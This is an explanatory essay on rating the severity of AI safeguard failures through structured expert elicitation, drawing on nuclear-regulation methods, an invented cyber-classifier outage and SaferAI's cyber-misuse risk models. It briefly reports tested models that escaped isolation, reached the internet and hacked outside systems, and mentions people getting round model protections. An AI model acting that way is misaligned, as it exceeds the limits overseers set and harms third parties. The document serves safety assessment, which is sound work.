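# Structured expert elicitation for rating the severity of AI safeguard failures

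## What a severity rating has to estimate

In structured expert elicitation, specialists give numerical estimates and say how unsure they are, following a procedure that the organiser fixes and records in advance. Analysts use it when a decision needs a number that neither past records nor a tested model can supply. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have used it for decades. Developers and regulators of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems now face a similar problem when a safety measure on one of these systems fails and they have to judge how serious the failure was.

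A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. A common kind is the classifier, a separate program that checks users' messages and the model's replies and blocks what looks dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs such classifiers in real time to block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *finding* is a documented failure or weakness of a safeguard, reported by an inspector, an auditor, an outside evaluator or the developer. The *severity rating* is the band someone assigns to the finding, such as minor or critical.

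Findings of this kind already exist. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* describes a failure at Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for their developers. The guards that should have isolated its tests failed, and models reached the internet and in some cases hacked into outside systems. Irregular's chief executive blamed a configuration error.

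In both cases, the severity rating should reflect how much the failure added to the risk of harm, not how alarming it sounds. A gap covering 133 million exchanges adds little risk if few of the users wanted a weapon and other barriers would have stopped those who did. A gap that a capable group found could add a great deal of risk even if it lasted only one afternoon.

### An invented finding

The running example is an invented finding. A developer sells access to a model that is good at writing and analysing code. A classifier blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. A misconfiguration switches the classifier off for a tenth of the model's traffic, and an engineer notices and restores it 14 days later. The model's own training to refuse such requests keeps working throughout. Nobody has traced an attack to the gap.

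To rate this invented finding, an analyst has to compare it with something. The right comparison is the *reference case*: the same 14 days, model and users, with the classifier running on all traffic. What the rating has to estimate is then a difference:

added risk = expected harm with the failure − expected harm in the reference case

Expected harm here means the damage of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The second term, the expected harm with a working classifier, is above zero because the classifier misses some requests and attackers have other tools. It also differs from the risk in a world where attackers had no useful help from AI, which is the starting point of several AI risk models. Using that starting point would attribute the model's whole contribution to cybercrime to the misconfiguration, including what would have got past the classifier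 anyway.

The share of traffic exposed measures the added risk only if attackers' requests are spread as evenly as everyone else's. A tenth of the traffic for 14 days equals 1.4 days of full traffic, or about 0.4% of a year's use. But if one group noticed which route was unfiltered and sent all its requests down it, the exposed share of that group's requests would rise from 10% towards 100%, and the traffic count alone would not show the change.

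### How a nuclear regulator gets the number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated inspection findings by added risk since 2000, currently under the rules in its *Significance Determination Process* (2026). Inspectors start from what the plant's operator did wrong. If a pump broke because the operator lacked an adequate maintenance procedure, the finding would be the lack of that procedure, not the broken pump. The staff then estimate how far the resulting condition raised risk above the plant's baseline.

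They do this with a computer model of the individual plant, built from event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of outside power, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees trace the failure of a system back to failed parts and human errors. The NRC (2012) describes standard input data for how often mishaps begin and how well equipment and people perform, and analysts can change these inputs to fit the plant and the event. An analyst can therefore run the model once as normal and once with the pump marked as failed, and subtract. According to the NRC, each plant model has a module that does this kind of calculation. The result is the change in core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core.

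How long the fault lasted also counts. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model gives a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year normally and 8 in 100,000 with the pump out of action. The difference is 6 in 100,000. If the pump was out for 30 days, about 8% of a year, the increase averaged over the year is about 5 in a million. The NRC's bands turn that number into a colour:

| Band | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
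|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 |

The made-up pump finding is White. If the same fault had lasted all year, the finding would have been Yellow. A finding can reach Red without an accident, because the number measures what could have happened.

This model is only partly *validated*, meaning checked against outcomes that nobody used to build it. Core damage accidents are far too rare to test the total, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and test many of the inputs. Some findings fit none of the quantitative tools. For those, the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) provides a way to use qualitative criteria, so the regulator still sometimes relies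 on judgment.

### Why frontier AI has no such model

A *risk model* for AI would turn the state of a system and its safeguards into the probability and size of harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) split building one into two tasks: laying out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and estimating how likely and how damaging each path is. They find that public attempts at the second task largely stop at measuring what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model, but it leaves out who would attack, which targets they would choose and how the attack would reach them. The paper lists validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as future work. Without those links, nobody can rerun the invented finding with the classifier "repaired" the way an NRC analyst can rerun a plant's risk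 model.

Severity is hard to estimate partly because few harms from frontier AI have a documented cause, which leaves little data for computing a failure rate. Engineers can draw a fault tree for a reactor's cooling system because they designed it part by part, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers fitted to data, and Touzet and colleagues point out that its developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. Laboratory results also may not carry over to other settings.

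People who want to misuse a model look for gaps in its safeguards and change their methods when they find one, so past failure rates can mislead even where they exist. A pump's failure rate, by contrast, does not rise because an operator elsewhere left a valve shut.

The pace of change in AI is another difficulty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change, and note that most AI-specific risk standards date from before general-purpose systems. The NRC aims to issue a final rating within 255 days of identifying a problem, and a nuclear plant changes little in that time. An AI developer may have replaced the model by then, along with the safeguards whose failure statistics someone had begun to collect.

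Work on the gap has started. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the European Commission's AI Office has set up a consortium under the consulting firm Capgemini to model emerging cyber offence risks and build evaluation tools. Researchers have also published AI risk models, though many of the numbers in them come from experts.

### Two uses of experts

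Experts can supply one missing part of a tested model, or their judgment can replace the model entirely. The same people might do both, but the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

A plant model may have a gap in its data, such as how often operators under stress fail to open a certain valve within half an hour. A panel estimates that one probability, and the model uses it to calculate the core damage frequency. If the panel's estimate is double the true value, the calculated frequency will generally be at most double what it should be, and usually much closer, because only some accident sequences involve that valve. The specialists have probably watched operators in training, so they have had some chance to learn from their mistakes.

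For the invented finding, a panel would have to supply nearly every part of the estimate. Its members must decide which routes lead from an unfiltered request to a damaged company, how many attackers were likely to be using the exposed traffic, how much of their work the classifier would have stopped, and what the extra damage would cost. They must also judge how these quantities depend on each other, since skilled attackers may be both the most likely to find the gap and the least in need of the AI model. If they forget a route, there is no surrounding model that would reveal the omission.

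Errors can also compound. Suppose the panel reaches its answer by multiplying five quantities and each estimate is twice too high. The product is then 32 times too high, an error larger than the factor of ten that each of the NRC's two middle bands spans. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but experts who have all read the same few incident reports may well err in the same direction. Almost none of them has ever learned how an estimate of this sort turned out. A panel that replaces a model therefore needs good specialists, a record of their reasoning that others can examine step by step, and a range around every number that reflects the experts' actual uncertainty.

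### Structured elicitation and where it came from

A developer gets an informal expert opinion when it asks its head of security how bad the invented finding was. The answer might be "minor, it was only a tenth of the traffic". That might be right, but nobody can tell which harms the head of security considered, what they compared the finding to, or whether a colleague would have answered differently.

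In a structured elicitation, the organiser decides in advance how to choose the experts, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Each expert receives the same facts about the 14 days and gives a range as well as a best estimate. The range is often given as *quantiles*, the values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The organiser keeps the answers and the reasons. The answers are still guesses, but the procedure allows an outsider to find the weak step and challenge it. The NRC (2021) has a similar requirement for its own ratings, that technically knowledgeable people inside and outside the agency should be able to understand each determination and its basis.

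Structured expert elicitation has its origins in military research and nuclear safety studies. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working for the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. They kept the experts apart and questioned them in repeated rounds, which became the core of the Delphi method. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the accident risk of nuclear plants, and it used expert judgment where failure data were lacking. Reviewers later concluded that it had understated its uncertainties. Its successor, NUREG-1150, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed in 1990, used panels of experts trained in probability to answer the hardest questions about five plants, and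 documented their reasoning. The NRC has since issued guidelines for such panels.

### Who would use the ratings

Developers are the first users of severity ratings, since they have to decide what to repair and whether to restrict a model in the meantime. Some have also promised to quantify risk. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, includes Risk Reports that do this across all of the company's deployed models. If a safeguard was off for two weeks, the reported figure may be too low, and someone has to estimate by how much.

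Regulators are the other obvious users, above all in the European Union. The AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and the monitoring of models after release.

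Providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models). They must use at least state-of-the-art methods, but they can choose the format of the estimate, for example a probability distribution, a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

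AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance over current practice, in which companies often overlook risk modelling. That seems fair, but because the format is open, two providers could both write "moderate" for risks that differ by a factor of a hundred. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are already hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

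Measure 3.4 also concerns the risk from a whole model, whereas a severity rating concerns one failure. Other parts of the Code come closer to addressing individual failures. Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and a near miss can oblige them to update the report in which they justify a model's risk as acceptable. That report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's capabilities fully drawn out. In the invented finding, one safeguard was missing from a tenth of the traffic for two weeks. This puts the finding somewhere between those two states, but the comparison alone does not show where.

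Measure 3.1 lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information about a risk, but it does not prescribe when a provider should convene a panel or how to question it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the results of risk modelling, model tests and monitoring feed into the provider's estimate.

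## Deciding whether to convene a panel and how large a process to run

A panel takes specialists' time and delays the rating, so someone has to decide whether a finding warrants one and how elaborate it should be. The NRC has faced this decision for years, because its staff rate inspection findings to a deadline and sometimes lack a number required for the plant's risk model.

The staff used to fill such gaps by asking experts informally. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline For Risk Assessment Of Operating Events* (2005) offered a short written procedure to replace that habit. Boring, Gertman and colleagues wrote it at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, for the staff who rate inspection findings and the analysts who study events at running nuclear plants that could have led to core damage. Their guideline is the closest precedent for rating an AI safeguard failure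 within weeks.

### Looking for data first

Under the INL guideline, the analyst first tries to determine the failure rate from event reports, earlier research, the manufacturer's reliability figures, operating records and test results. If these are not enough, the analyst checks how much the problem could matter before turning to experts. An increase in core damage frequency of about one in a million per year, the top of the NRC's lowest band, does not justify an elicitation.

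Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, had earlier given similar conditions for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. They recommended considering a formal elicitation when nobody could reasonably get the data, when the uncertainties were large and mattered to the decision, when more than one model fitted the evidence, or when someone had to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption was cautious enough. They also worried that the US Department of Energy, which was planning the store, would use experts as an excuse not to collect data. An AI developer could be tempted to do the same, since interviewing three specialists is easier than searching two weeks of logs.

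If the developer in the invented finding kept the unfiltered traffic, it can run the repaired classifier on that traffic and count the requests that would have been blocked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier flags 1,200 requests from 90 accounts, and that the model refused 900 of them because of its training. The model answered the other 300, so a panel does not have to estimate that number. Requests that a working classifier would also have missed do not count toward the total.

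The developer cannot tell from the logs who was behind the 90 accounts or what they did with the answers. With no risk model to run, it can try extreme assumptions. The finding is minor if every account belonged to a student or a security researcher, but it could be critical if one belonged to a capable criminal group. Because these ratings differ and the developer can't quickly settle the question from other records, the finding warrants a panel. If the finding had stayed in the lowest band even under the pessimistic assumption, the developer could have written down its reasoning without convening a panel.

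### The INL procedure, step by step

The guideline consists largely of five worksheets, A to E. On Worksheet A, the analyst describes the problem, lists the background documents, gives the results of any initial analysis, and states the assumptions and exactly what the expert has to estimate. The analyst has to finish this sheet before contacting anyone, and every expert gets an identical copy.

Boring and colleagues recommend three experts, or at least two, preferably from different kinds of organisation. Staff rating an inspection finding may use one if time is short. The analyst interviews each expert separately, face to face if possible, and fills in Worksheet B. The expert first explains the problem back to the analyst, which exposes misunderstandings, and then names the factors and assumptions that matter. Finally, the expert gives a median and a 95% quantile for the probability of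 failure. The numbers come last because earlier elicitations ran into trouble when analysts pressed experts for them too soon.

If the estimates agree within a factor of three, a meeting is usually unnecessary. If they differ by more, the analyst brings the experts together, typically within a week, for about an hour. The analyst reads out each estimate and the average, the experts discuss them, and anyone may revise. The analyst aims for consensus but does not extend the meeting to get it. The analyst records the discussion, any dissent and the combined estimate on Worksheet C, then enters the estimate in the plant's risk model. Worksheet D is the equivalent for human errors. The experts rate conditions such as stress and the quality of written procedures, and a formula converts their ratings into a probability.

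In one worked example, based on a real incident, air got into a pipe feeding a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. Two engineers estimated how likely the pumps would have been to fail in an emergency. The first took 25 minutes and gave a median of 10% and an upper value of 20%. The second took 40 minutes and gave 25% and 90%. Their medians differed by only a factor of 2.5, so the analyst held no meeting.

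But the engineers disagreed more than the medians indicate. One was reassured because the air bubbles seemed well dispersed and the pumps would already be running. The other thought everything depended on the size of the break in the cooling system. Their upper values were 4.5 times apart, and Boring and colleagues concede that a meeting to discuss these values might have been worthwhile. For a severity rating, the upper value can matter more than the median, because the worst plausible outcome may put a finding in a higher band. If the factor-of-three rule is adapted to AI, it should apply to both the medians and the upper values.

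The example also contains mistakes. The worksheet gives combined values of 15% and 57.5%, but the engineers' answers average 17.5% and 55%. The spreadsheet then turns the two values into a probability curve, using the formula for the curve's peak where it needs the median, so the curve actually has a median of about 24%. These errors are small compared with the width of a severity band, but they got into the official demonstration of the method, and the guideline includes no step for an independent reviewer to catch them.

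### What the short version leaves out

Kotra and colleagues set out a full nine-step procedure. Besides the specialists, it involves someone trained in statistics and in eliciting probabilities, and a generalist who understands how the results will be used. The specialists help break the problem into simpler questions. Before giving any estimates, they practise expressing their beliefs as probabilities and learn about the biases that could distort their estimates.

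The INL guideline has one analyst do all the organising. It omits the 5% quantile, and it also omits training because training takes time and may bring little benefit. Staff rating an inspection finding have 90 days for the whole analysis, while those studying operating events may have up to a year. The raters therefore also skip large panels and typically skip the sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when an input changes.

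These cuts are easier to defend when experts fill one gap in a model than when they replace the whole model, as they would for the invented finding. Boring and colleagues refer analysts to a more comprehensive method when the stakes are high enough to need a larger or multidisciplinary group. They set that threshold at around 1 in 10,000 per year, where the NRC's red band begins.

### The four SSHAC levels

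The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published the best-known larger method in 1997, after a dispute over conflicting estimates of earthquake risk at US nuclear plants. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255, November 2024) summarises its four levels of effort and adapts the method to other subjects.

At Level 1, a small team of "technical integrators" does nearly all the work. They study the evidence and turn it into a single distribution meant to cover the range of views in their field. At Level 2, the team also consults outside specialists. Resource experts explain particular data or models without taking sides, while proponent experts defend an interpretation. There may be up to two workshops.

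Level 3 has a larger team of integrators under a leader, a separate data team and at least three workshops. The integrators still write the final distribution. At Level 4, a panel of evaluators makes the judgments, and a separate team runs the discussions and combines the results. Under the original rules, reviewers of Level 1 and 2 studies joined after much of the work was finished, while reviewers of Level 3 and 4 studies followed the work throughout and could object in time to change it. Updated rules from 2018 extended this continuous review to all four levels.

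Each level takes more people, money and management than the one below. According to the NRC, each higher level also "presumably" produces judgments that deserve more confidence. That assumption is reasonable, but testing it would require putting the same question through two levels and comparing the answers with the actual outcome.

### Fitting the process to the problem

The 2024 guidance sets out ten steps, from defining the problem to peer review, and does not require analysts to pick a SSHAC level. Every elicitation should include all ten steps, but one person can fill several roles and the organiser can combine workshops. The organiser chooses the scale based on how much the answer matters for safety, how many kinds of expertise it needs and how much experts disagree. The NRC advises against a panel when analysis could resolve the uncertainty, or when there are too few experts to represent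 the field. It also warns against choosing a panel just to save money, because a good one is expensive.

Before finishing the guidance, the NRC tried a draft on three problems, mixing elements of Levels 2 and 3:

- To estimate how fire-damaged cables set off equipment by mistake, it used four proponent experts, three resource experts, four integrators and three reviewers, with three workshops and two further meetings for the integrators.
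- For errors by plant operators, there were four proponent experts, six resource experts, one integrator, two reviewers and two workshops.
- A study of leaking valves used six experts who both explained the data and made the judgments. The organisers interviewed them by video and then held one group meeting. There was no formal reviewer, though an NRC staff member did much of that work.

The pilots suggested that with more than six or seven proponent experts, workshops become hard to manage and the experts can no longer take in one another's arguments. The NRC advises against meeting for more than three days in a row, because people tire. Six experts attending three workshops of three days each would spend a combined 54 working days in meetings, not counting reading or travel, whereas the two engineers in the INL example spent a combined 65 minutes.

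Preparing the evidence can take longer than the meetings. The NRC recommends giving experts the data at least a month before the first workshop. In the operator-error pilot, they got it about two weeks before, too little time to study it properly. In the valve study, important design information arrived only a week before the interviews, partly because the plant had to find it and approve its release. Similar delays may well occur when an AI developer is asked for user logs or details of its safeguards.

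### A small trial

Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, used a draft of the NRC guidance on a much smaller budget to study how analysts should estimate whether plant operators would have enough time to complete a task in an emergency. Eight unpaid experts took part. Six attended a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop in July 2022. The other two answered by email, partly because they were so prominent that the rest might have deferred to them.

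In the workshop each expert had four or five minutes to answer each of three questions without interruption. Discussion followed, and the experts could change their answers. The organisers wrote up the session and sent each participant the record to correct. The process took between one and two months, from the June invitations to the draft record. There was no money for training, a pilot run or independent review, though three observers attended and asked for clarification.

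Individual phone calls and emails beforehand helped everyone understand the questions in the same way, and fixed speaking times kept forceful people from dominating. The experts' jobs affected their answers. Industry consultants, who build complete plant models, saw some questions differently from NRC staff, who assess particular events, so a panel drawn from one group would have missed the other's perspective. The experts adopted one member's suggestion that detailed probabilities are unnecessary when operators clearly have too little time or clearly have plenty. The developer in the invented finding used the same reasoning when it tried extreme assumptions before calling a panel.

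The trial by Coles and colleagues showed that busy specialists will give a few hours to a well-organised discussion. It only partly supports their conclusion that a little extra structure brought the benefits of a formal elicitation, because they had no unstructured group for comparison and asked for experience and advice, not numbers. The trial therefore cannot show that specialists would give good probabilities without training.

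### Choosing a size for the invented finding

The table compares the options. The last column is partly a judgment, based on how people have used each process and what each one leaves out.

| Process | Time | Experts | Independent review | Suitable stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | Days, if the records are at hand | None | A colleague can check the search | The rating is the same under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions |
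| INL guideline | Interviews of under an hour in the example, plus a one-hour meeting if needed; 90 days for the whole rating | 2–3, or 1 if time is short | None | One missing number in an existing model |
| Small workshop, as run by Coles and colleagues | One to two months | 6, plus 2 by email | None, but observers attended | Gathering knowledge before a larger decision |
| SSHAC Level 1 or 2 | Up to two workshops | A small team, with outside specialists at Level 2 | Late in the original rules, continuous since 2018 | Several uncertain numbers and moderate disagreement |
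| SSHAC Level 3 or 4 | At least three workshops | A larger team at Level 3, a panel of evaluators at Level 4 | Continuous | Disputed questions with very large consequences, such as earthquake hazard at a nuclear plant |

Suppose the rating of the invented finding is due six weeks after the engineer noticed the gap. Six weeks is too short for Levels 3 and 4. The INL procedure would fit the deadline, but two or three people are unlikely to know enough about criminal hacking, the behaviour of AI models and the losses companies suffer from attacks. Experts may also answer outside their field when the panel is too narrow. In the valve study, most experts answered every question regardless of speciality, and the project's report listed this as a possible source of bias.

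A sensible size would be close to Level 2, with five experts, an organiser trained in probability and one reviewer who follows the work from the first week. The developer spends that week searching its logs and writing the background sheet. In the second and third weeks, the experts read the sheet, get 90 minutes of training and give their estimates in one-hour interviews. They meet online for half a day in the fourth week. The last two weeks are for checking the record and answering the reviewer. Each expert spends about a day and a half on the process, including five or six hours of reading.

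This schedule requires a prompt start and leaves much less reading time than the NRC recommends, so the background sheet has to be short. Repairs should not wait for the panel. The developer can assign a provisional rating in the first week, using the pessimistic assumption, and replace it later. If new evidence turns up after that, such as an attack traced to one of the 90 accounts, the organiser should go back to the experts. Both the INL guideline and Kotra and colleagues provide for this.

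### A standing panel or a new one each time

The six-week plan assumes that the developer can find five suitable people almost at once. Boring and colleagues noted that there was no directory of nuclear experts and no way to pay those who did not already work for the NRC, so they advised analysts to favour people who did. A new AI panel would also need contracts, confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest checks before anyone read about the finding.

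Members of a standing panel train only once, so they can start within days. They would probably also judge similar findings more consistently than a new group each time, and the organiser could record their estimates over time and check them against later events.

A standing panel's weaknesses come from using the same people repeatedly. Specialists in cyberattacks are little help when a biological classifier fails. Members who work together for years may stop questioning assumptions they share, and those who depend on one developer for regular fees may hesitate to call its failures critical. Kotra and colleagues describe criticism of the Department of Energy for relying almost entirely on its own experts and contractors, with little or no outside review. Recruiting a new panel for each finding reduces this dependence, but it is slower, and a developer in a hurry will tend to call people it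 already knows.

A standing pool of experts would avoid recruiting from scratch, which could use up half the time when a rating is due in six weeks. A group of developers, or a regulator, could keep about 20 people from several fields trained and under contract, and choose five for each finding after checking for conflicts of interest. The reviewer would come from outside the pool. Minor findings would never reach the pool, because the log search and the extreme assumptions would settle them first. This design is inferred from the nuclear experience and has not been tested, and the pool would cost money even in months without a serious finding. Panels of language models would be cheaper still, if their estimates proved good enough.

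## Writing the questions, with three AI risk panels as cases

If a panel's organiser simply asks five experts how serious the classifier gap in the invented finding was, their answers could differ a hundredfold even if they agree on every fact, because one may be thinking of the worst attack that could have followed and another of the most likely outcome.

A usable question has one true answer, even if nobody ever learns it. To check the wording, the organiser can imagine a person who knows every fact about the past and the future. If that person would still have to ask what "serious" means, the wording is too vague.

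### What the wording has to settle

The organiser first defines the quantity that the experts will estimate. "Damage" could mean the ransom a company pays, its total recovery cost or the attackers' profit. For the invented finding, the organiser chooses the victims' total loss in US dollars, including repairs and lost business. Harms that are hard to express in dollars, such as a hospital turning patients away, need a separate question.

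The organiser sets one window for the exposure, here the 14 days the gap lasted, and another for the harm. The harm window is longer, say 12 months from the start of the gap, because an attacker can save an answer and use it months later.

The organiser also has to specify in the question who counts as an attacker. Students and security researchers send requests that the classifier blocks, and most of them do no harm. The organiser limits the question to people or groups who meant to damage someone else's systems, and counts a group with five accounts as one attacker.

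The experts should assume that the model's own refusal training still worked, as it did, and that companies protected themselves as they normally do. Without that instruction, one expert might assume that companies respond to better attacks with better protection, while another assumes that they don't.

Finally, the reference case should appear in the question as well as in the background sheet. Otherwise, an expert who has spent months thinking about AI risk may compare the gap with a world that has no AI.

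Three AI risk studies from 2025 and 2026 involved similar choices. They were designed to estimate the risk from AI in general, not to rate a safeguard failure, but each used a form of question that an organiser might copy.

### Estimating the parts and calculating the whole

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of how attackers might use AI against computer systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios ranging from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario names a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. In one, a moderately skilled ransomware group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, copies and encrypts the company's data, and demands money.

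The nine models share one formula:

expected loss per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $200,000 of damage, the total loss would be $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the loss would roughly double, although none of the changes looks dramatic. Someone who estimated the total directly could easily miss this.

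Murray and colleagues also split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network, spreading through it and copying data out. An attack in their models succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the experts estimate the chance of each step given that the one before it worked. If half of all attempts get in, 60% of those spread and 80% of those encrypt the data, then 24% of attempts succeed. An expert who instead gave the chance of spreading for all attempts, including those that never got in, would count the first failure twice.

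The starting values assume that AI gives attackers no useful help. The team took them from incident reports, police and government data, and security companies. One specialist reviewed each model. The experts then estimated what each factor would become if attackers had an AI system of a stated ability.

The team described that ability using two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The team would tell an expert that the AI can solve a particular task and all easier ones, and the expert would then estimate, for example, the chance of getting into the company's network. Anyone can check such a condition, and the answers remain usable when a developer releases a new model, since an analyst can look up which tasks the new model solves.

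The weak point is the link between the benchmark tasks and the attacks. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on it. Models also don't all solve the tasks in the same order, so "this task and all easier ones" may not exactly describe any real system.

#### The human panel

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one of the study's nine risk models, which covers a ransomware attack on small companies. Language models simulating experts supplied the corresponding estimates for the other eight, so the human panel provides little support for those.

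Even one model required a lot of work from the experts. It had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so each person had to give 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, in each of two rounds. According to Murray and colleagues, this takes weeks or months. To reduce the work, they left out any factor whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. AI could raise such a probability by at most 15 percentage points, so leaving these factors out probably made little difference.

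For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. An expert might give a best guess of 30%, a range of 20% to 50%, and 80% confidence in that range. The nine experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered alone again. An earlier SaferAI pilot had tried the approach on a single factor.

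#### From answers to a simulated total

The team turned each answer into a probability curve. For probabilities, it used the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that lie entirely between 0 and 1 and so never produce an impossible value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used the PERT distribution, which stretches a beta curve between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*, with its peak at *m*. The mean of a PERT curve is

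mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The expert's best guess is the peak of the curve, and a computer chooses *a* and *b* to match the stated range and confidence.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 4 attackers and the fitted curve runs from 1 to 20. The mean is (1 + 16 + 20) / 6, or about 6.2, which is higher than the best guess because the curve extends much further above the peak than below it. If three independent factors all had this shape, the product of the best guesses would be too low by a factor of about 3.7. Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine best guesses directly, because a best guess is usually the peak of an expert's curve, and multiplying the peaks does not give the peak or the mean of the product.

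They used Monte Carlo simulation instead. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get a total yearly loss. The results of many runs form a distribution. All the values in a run come from the same expert so that the total reflects one person's view. For example, one expert may think that AI will attract many clumsy attackers, and another that it will help a few skilled ones. Multiplying the first expert's number of attackers by the second's chance of success would give a total that neither believes.

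#### What the answers looked like

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the AI in the question became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that part of this may be an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, no expert can claim that AI will double that rate, but an expert can claim that AI will bring ten times as many attackers. Either way, the quantities contribute a large share of the uncertainty when the estimates are multiplied together, so an organiser with an hour per expert should spend most of it on them.

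Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know their colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. These correlations indicate how some experts treat disagreement, but not who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

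Two answers look like slips. One expert gave an estimate a third as high as the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. An organiser who checks answers during the interview can catch both kinds of slip and ask whether the expert meant the answer.

A minority of very high outcomes pulled the mean of the simulated total above the range that contains the middle half of the results. A rating based on the mean would depend heavily on how the experts imagined those outcomes. Murray and colleagues concede that people are bad at estimating rare, extreme losses by intuition, and suggest modelling them separately.

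They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can already help with comparisons, such as which kind of attack to defend against first. They argue for publishing the numbers anyway because critics can then see exactly which estimate they dispute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a claim that AI will raise risk "significantly" is hard to disprove, whereas people can check a predicted tenfold rise in damage against later loss figures. Both are good reasons to write numbers down, but they don't show that these particular numbers are close to the truth.

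#### The missing safeguard

The biggest gap in SaferAI's models for rating severity is that they contain no safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because people still find ways around the protections on the best AI models. They suggest that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Taken literally, their current assumption would make every classifier failure harmless, since an attacker who already has full access gains nothing when a classifier stops working.

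With the extra factor, the models could give a rough price for a failure:

added risk = increase in the share of attackers with unrestricted access × (loss with unrestricted AI − loss without AI)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that one kind of attack costs $100 million a year without AI and would cost $300 million if every attacker had unrestricted AI. A failure that raised the share of attackers with unrestricted AI from 60% to 63% would add $6 million a year, or about $230,000 over 14 days. Someone who forgot the reference case and attributed the whole $200 million difference to the failure would get $7.7 million for the same 14 days, 33 times as much.

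This formula is crude because it treats all attackers as alike and assigns no value to partial access, such as when a model answers some dangerous requests and refuses others. But it shows which number a panel would still have to supply, one that SaferAI's experts never had to estimate.

### Asking for the risk itself

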